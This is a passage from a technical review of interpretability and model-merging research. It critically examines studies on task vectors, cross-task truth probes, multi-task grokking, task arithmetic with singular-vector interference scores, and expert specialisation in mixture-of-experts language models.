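| Sequences | Familiar subspace removed: loss on familiar / new sources | Other subspace removed: loss on familiar / new sources |
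|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% / 12% | 4% / 96% |
| Symbols | 132% / 13% | 2% / 100% |
| Linear rule | 84% / −1% | 3% / 85% |

A loss above 100 percent means the predictions became worse than they would be without any context. Together with the random-direction control described earlier, this result shows a clear double dissociation.

Yan and colleagues say that the orthogonality still lacks a theoretical explanation, and that finding the second subspace doesn't explain how the model computes its answers for new sources. Their framework also only works for sequences that can be summarised compactly. When they trained a model on hidden strings of matching brackets, its activity depended on the whole string so far, and no fixed activity task vector described it.

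Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were simple operations on words, such as translating into French or giving the opposite. As the prompt gave more examples, the activity approached the correct activity task vector, most clearly in the middle layers. Unnatural variants of the tasks produced activity nearly orthogonal to the familiar subspace. This second result is weak evidence, because three tasks span only a plane, and a random direction would also be nearly orthogonal to it. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activity has 3,584 dimensions, a random direction would have only about 0.06 percent of its squared length in that plane. They did not intervene on the pretrained models, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

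### A direction for correct answers that changes with the task

A linear classifier can often predict from a language model's activations whether the model's answer to a question is correct. If the same direction in activation space worked for every task, one classifier could detect errors on all of them. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models and seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic.

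Each classifier was trained on one dataset, using the model's activity at the end of its answer, and then tested on the other six. Classifiers for factual recall worked fairly well on one another's datasets, but most other combinations failed. The cosine between two classifiers' directions was above 0.7 for the closest pair, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59), so the cosine accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in transfer.

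The results fit partly shared directions better than unrelated ones, so calling these directions "orthogonal" is too strong. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be well above chance. Estimation errors also make the measured cosines smaller than the true ones.

The classifiers might also differ even if the model represents correctness the same way in both tasks. Suppose that in each task, correct answers differ from wrong ones by the same vector, (1, 0). In task A, the activity also varies a lot along (1, 1) for reasons unrelated to correctness, and in task B it does so along (1, −1). The best classifier for A ignores this variation by reading along (1, −1), and the best one for B reads along (1, 1). These two directions are orthogonal, and neither classifier works well on the other task.

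Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer probably fails because the activity for different tasks forms separate clusters, but separate clusters alone can't explain the failure. They measured how well each classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones within a single dataset. Shifting all the activity for that dataset by a constant vector adds the same amount to every answer's score, so the ranking doesn't change. The direction of the signal, or of the other variation, must also differ between tasks.

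They also trained classifiers that use as few units as possible. For most pairs of tasks, the units these classifiers used overlapped by less than 15 percent. But when several units carry the same information, such a classifier may pick any of them, so low overlap need not mean that different units carry the signal for each task.

Training a classifier on several tasks helped only if they included the target task. A classifier trained on the other six tasks did substantially worse than one trained on the target task alone, but one trained on all seven came close to the single-task classifiers on every task. One direction can therefore serve all seven tasks reasonably well, but researchers can't find it without examples from each. The study shows which directions predict a correct answer, but this evidence is correlational and doesn't show which ones the model uses to produce it.

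### Addition and multiplication in one small transformer

Some networks fit their training data early but start to answer new examples correctly only much later, which is called grokking. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, studied this in two-layer transformers that received two numbers and calculated their sum and their product, each modulo 97. Some also calculated the sum of the squares. Each calculation had its own readout, or head, with 97 outputs, but all the heads read the same 128-dimensional activity at the same time.

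The weights of different heads have cosine similarities near zero, and the tasks' gradients have low cosine similarities. Xu concludes from this that the tasks occupy non-overlapping subspaces, but neither finding supports that conclusion.

In networks with three tasks, the cosines between heads stayed between −0.01 and 0.008. Each head has 97 × 128 weights, or about 12,400, so the cosine between two random heads would typically have a magnitude of about 0.009. The cosines were also near zero throughout training, so there is little sign that learning separated the heads.

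A cosine of zero between two heads doesn't mean that they read different subspaces. Suppose the two outputs of head A read along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of head B read along (0, 1) and (1, 0). As lists of weights, the heads are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their dot product is zero, but both heads read the same plane. Xu's heads each have 97 outputs and only 128 dimensions to read from, so they could avoid overlapping only if each used far fewer directions than it has outputs.

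The gradient cosines suggest the opposite. With the strongest weight decay (a pressure towards small weights), gradients for different tasks had cosines of 0.24 to 0.38, though the paper's discussion gives 0.15 to 0.28. The shared part of the network has more than 270,000 weights, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in size. Even gradients for the same task had cosines of only about 0.8 when computed on different examples. Sampling noise therefore lowers all these figures, and the true alignment between tasks is probably nearer 0.4. A positive cosine means a small learning step for one task also reduces the error on the other. With weaker weight decay, the cosines ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, so the tasks sometimes helped and sometimes hindered each other.

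Elsewhere in the paper, Xu argues nearly the opposite, that the tasks share overlapping directions in the weights. The evidence is that four to eight principal directions of the training path were usually enough to rebuild a network that could do every task. But the total change from the initial weights to the final ones is a single vector, so one well-chosen direction would rebuild the trained network exactly. The number of principal directions needed depends on how the training path bends, not on how the tasks share weights.

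Xu also removed 10 percent of the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of the training path, which prevented grokking on every task. This is causal evidence about what learning requires, but the intervention affected all the tasks together, so it didn't test whether they are separate. A better test would remove the directions that one head relies on and measure the damage to the other calculations.

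### Merging models by adding weight task vectors

Suppose a developer has one pretrained model and several fine-tuned copies, each good at a different task. Merging tries to combine the copies into one model without further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, has three steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights θ₀ from each copy's weights to get its weight task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀.
2. Add up the weight task vectors.
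3. Multiply the sum by a scaling factor λ and add the result to the pretrained weights.

The merged model is therefore θ₀ + λ Σ τᵢ.

In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) explains why this can work. If each copy takes one step of gradient descent on its full dataset, its weight task vector is the negative gradient times the learning rate. The sum of these vectors is then exactly the step that joint training on all the tasks would take.

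Further training breaks this equality. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Task A's loss is half the squared distance to 1, and task B's is half the squared distance to 2. After one step, the separately trained copies are at 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.3, the same as joint training. After two steps, their sum is 0.57, while joint training reaches 0.54. After long training, the copies reach 1 and 2, so their sum is 3, twice the joint optimum of 1.5. Setting λ to 0.5 would correct this overshoot. But if each task depended on a different weight, the plain sum would already be right, and scaling it down would harm both tasks.

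In Crisostomi's experiments with image models, merging copies trained for one pass through the data worked about as well as merging fully trained copies. The weight changes in the first pass also largely set the direction of later changes. After ten passes, the task vector (the total change in the weights from training) still had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the task vector from the first pass.

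Crisostomi also reviews a condition for successful merging from earlier work by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. Under this condition, each weight task vector should change the model's outputs only for inputs from its own task. Because the condition concerns outputs, orthogonal weight changes don't guarantee it, for the same reason that orthogonal adapters don't guarantee that a model remembers old tasks.

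### How singular vectors reveal overlap

To compare two tasks' changes, researchers can take one layer at a time and split its change Δ into simple parts:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition splits the change that fine-tuning makes to a layer's weights into parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each part reads the input along a direction v and writes to the output along a direction u, with strength σ. The v directions are at right angles to one another, as are the u directions. Comparing the strongest v directions of two tasks with the overlap score shows whether fine-tuning on each task changed the layer's response to the same inputs.

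Fine-tuning changes are often simple in this sense. In an image model that Crisostomi examined, keeping only 3 percent of the parts lowered average accuracy over 20 tasks by about 1.5 percent. But in Xu's networks, which were trained from scratch on arithmetic, keeping half of the parts in each layer reduced accuracy to chance.

Crisostomi scores interference using both the input and output directions:

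interference = ‖(UᵀU − I) Σ (VᵀV − I)‖₁

U and V contain the u and v directions of all the tasks side by side, Σ contains the strengths, I is the identity matrix, and the outer bars denote the sum of the absolute values of all entries. If each task's directions are orthogonal to those of all the other tasks, UᵀU and VᵀV equal I and the score is zero.

For two tasks with one part each, the formula reduces to |u₁·u₂| × |v₁·v₂| × (σ₁ + σ₂). With dot products of 0.5 and 0.6 and strengths of 2 and 1, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.9. The score would be the same if the first dot product were −0.5, although the two tasks' changes would then partly cancel instead of reinforcing each other. The score would be zero if the tasks read the same input direction but wrote to orthogonal outputs, even though task B's change would still alter the layer's output on task A's inputs, which could disturb later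 layers.

The score is therefore a measure of possible interference. To find out whether overlap does harm, Crisostomi removed it and measured the merged model. The method keeps only the strongest parts of each task's change, then replaces all the u and v directions with the nearest set that is mutually orthogonal. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of what the separate fine-tuned models achieve:

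| Version of task arithmetic | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.5 | 72.1 | 66.8 |
| Strongest parts only | 75.2 | 71.0 | 66.3 |
| Orthogonal directions only | 82.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Both | 92.3 | 87.9 | 84.3 |

The two steps work best together because a layer can't have more mutually orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the directions for eight tasks can all be orthogonal if each task keeps only 96, but not if each keeps 768. The evidence is causal, since Crisostomi changed the weights and accuracy rose. However, making the directions orthogonal also alters each task's own weight change, so the gain may not come entirely from less interference.

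### Eight image tasks and eight language tasks

Xia merged image models trained to recognise handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, textures, cars, satellite images and two sets of scenes. The overlap between pairs of models averaged 0.179, more than eight times the chance level, and reached 0.338 for the most similar pair.

The cosine between complete weight task vectors also indicates a small amount of sharing that is well above chance. The average was 0.083, which is close to orthogonal. Chance would give about 0.001 for a single 768-by-768 matrix, which has about 590,000 weights, and even less for the complete vectors.

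Xia's method removes the part of each task's weight change that lies along the 16 strongest input directions of any other task. The merged model reached an average accuracy of 89.5 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for task arithmetic. Xia had already tuned task arithmetic's scaling factor for the best result, so the smaller size of the remaining changes can't explain the gain, which means the overlapping parts did harm the merged model.

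It is less clear that the harm came from conflicts between particular pairs of tasks. A simpler version deleted the strongest directions of the summed change, regardless of which tasks overlapped, and still reached 86.5 percent, achieving about four fifths of the improvement.

With eight language tasks, which overlapped about as much, deleting the shared directions reduced accuracy instead. Accuracy averaged 31.4 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for task arithmetic. Part of the gap arises because Xia's method uses no scaling factor, and task arithmetic without one scored only 39.8 percent. A variant that kept the changes the tasks had in common, and deleted overlap only from the rest, reached 69.5 percent. This suggests that the shared directions carry changes that all the language tasks need, although Xia did not test this directly.

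### Whether experts specialise by task

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model could therefore be explicitly modular if the router sent different tasks to different experts. Most studies of whether this happens compare domains of text, such as medicine, mathematics and code, which are broader than the tasks in earlier sections.

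Early results appear to conflict on whether experts specialise by domain. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes a Russian-language model in which texts could be grouped by domain using only how often each expert was active. *RouterInterp* (2026) compares each domain's share of the tokens sent to an expert with that domain's share of all the text. The two shares were similar for most experts and domains, which matches an older finding for the Mixtral model.

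The two results are compatible, because many weak preferences spread over all the experts in a model can identify a domain even if no expert is devoted to it. *RouterInterp* also suggests that each expert handles scattered, narrow topics, which average out within a broad domain.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in small operations. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE promotes closing brackets in mathematical formatting, and one in an early layer helps complete chemical names. The researchers had a language model write a short description of each expert, and another model could usually recognise text that activated the expert from this description.

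Herbst and colleagues then wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. In 80 percent of the control cases, where the sentence matched a different expert, the router did not select the expert being tested. The researchers call this causal attribution, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing any experts. The test therefore doesn't show that these experts are necessary, since another expert might make the same contribution if one were removed.

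Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied single units inside the experts of six models. They scored each unit by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including how strongly the router weighted its expert, and selected the top 6.25 percent for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of these units. Different domains shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Task format also mattered, since within a domain, multiple-choice questions and tasks that required written answers shared an average of only 35 percent.

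Each domain's units were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained units for other domains. The router sent more of a domain's text, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model, to the experts with an unusually large share of that domain's units. This explains how routing can favour some domains even though the experts are mixed. These models are more like the recurrent networks in which units specialised by computation and tasks shared some units than like a model with one module per task.

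These overlaps are correlational, but Zhou and colleagues also removed a domain's most important units and confirmed that the model relied on them. In another experiment, they deleted half of the units in the experts of the Qwen3 model. When they used text from eleven domains to choose which units to keep, the model solved less than 1 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When they used only five domains that involve generating text, it solved 63 percent and also kept 80 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice questions. Which abilities survived therefore depended on which units they kept, although the abilities were not fully separate.

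Changing the training objective can make experts specialise much more clearly. In the experiments of *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training spread each task over many experts, and so did training with an added incentive to use all the experts equally. Training with an explicit incentive to route by task sent each task mostly to one expert. Only the objective changed, so this is causal evidence that the routing incentive produced the specialisation. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases, so these models gained little accuracy by separating their tasks.
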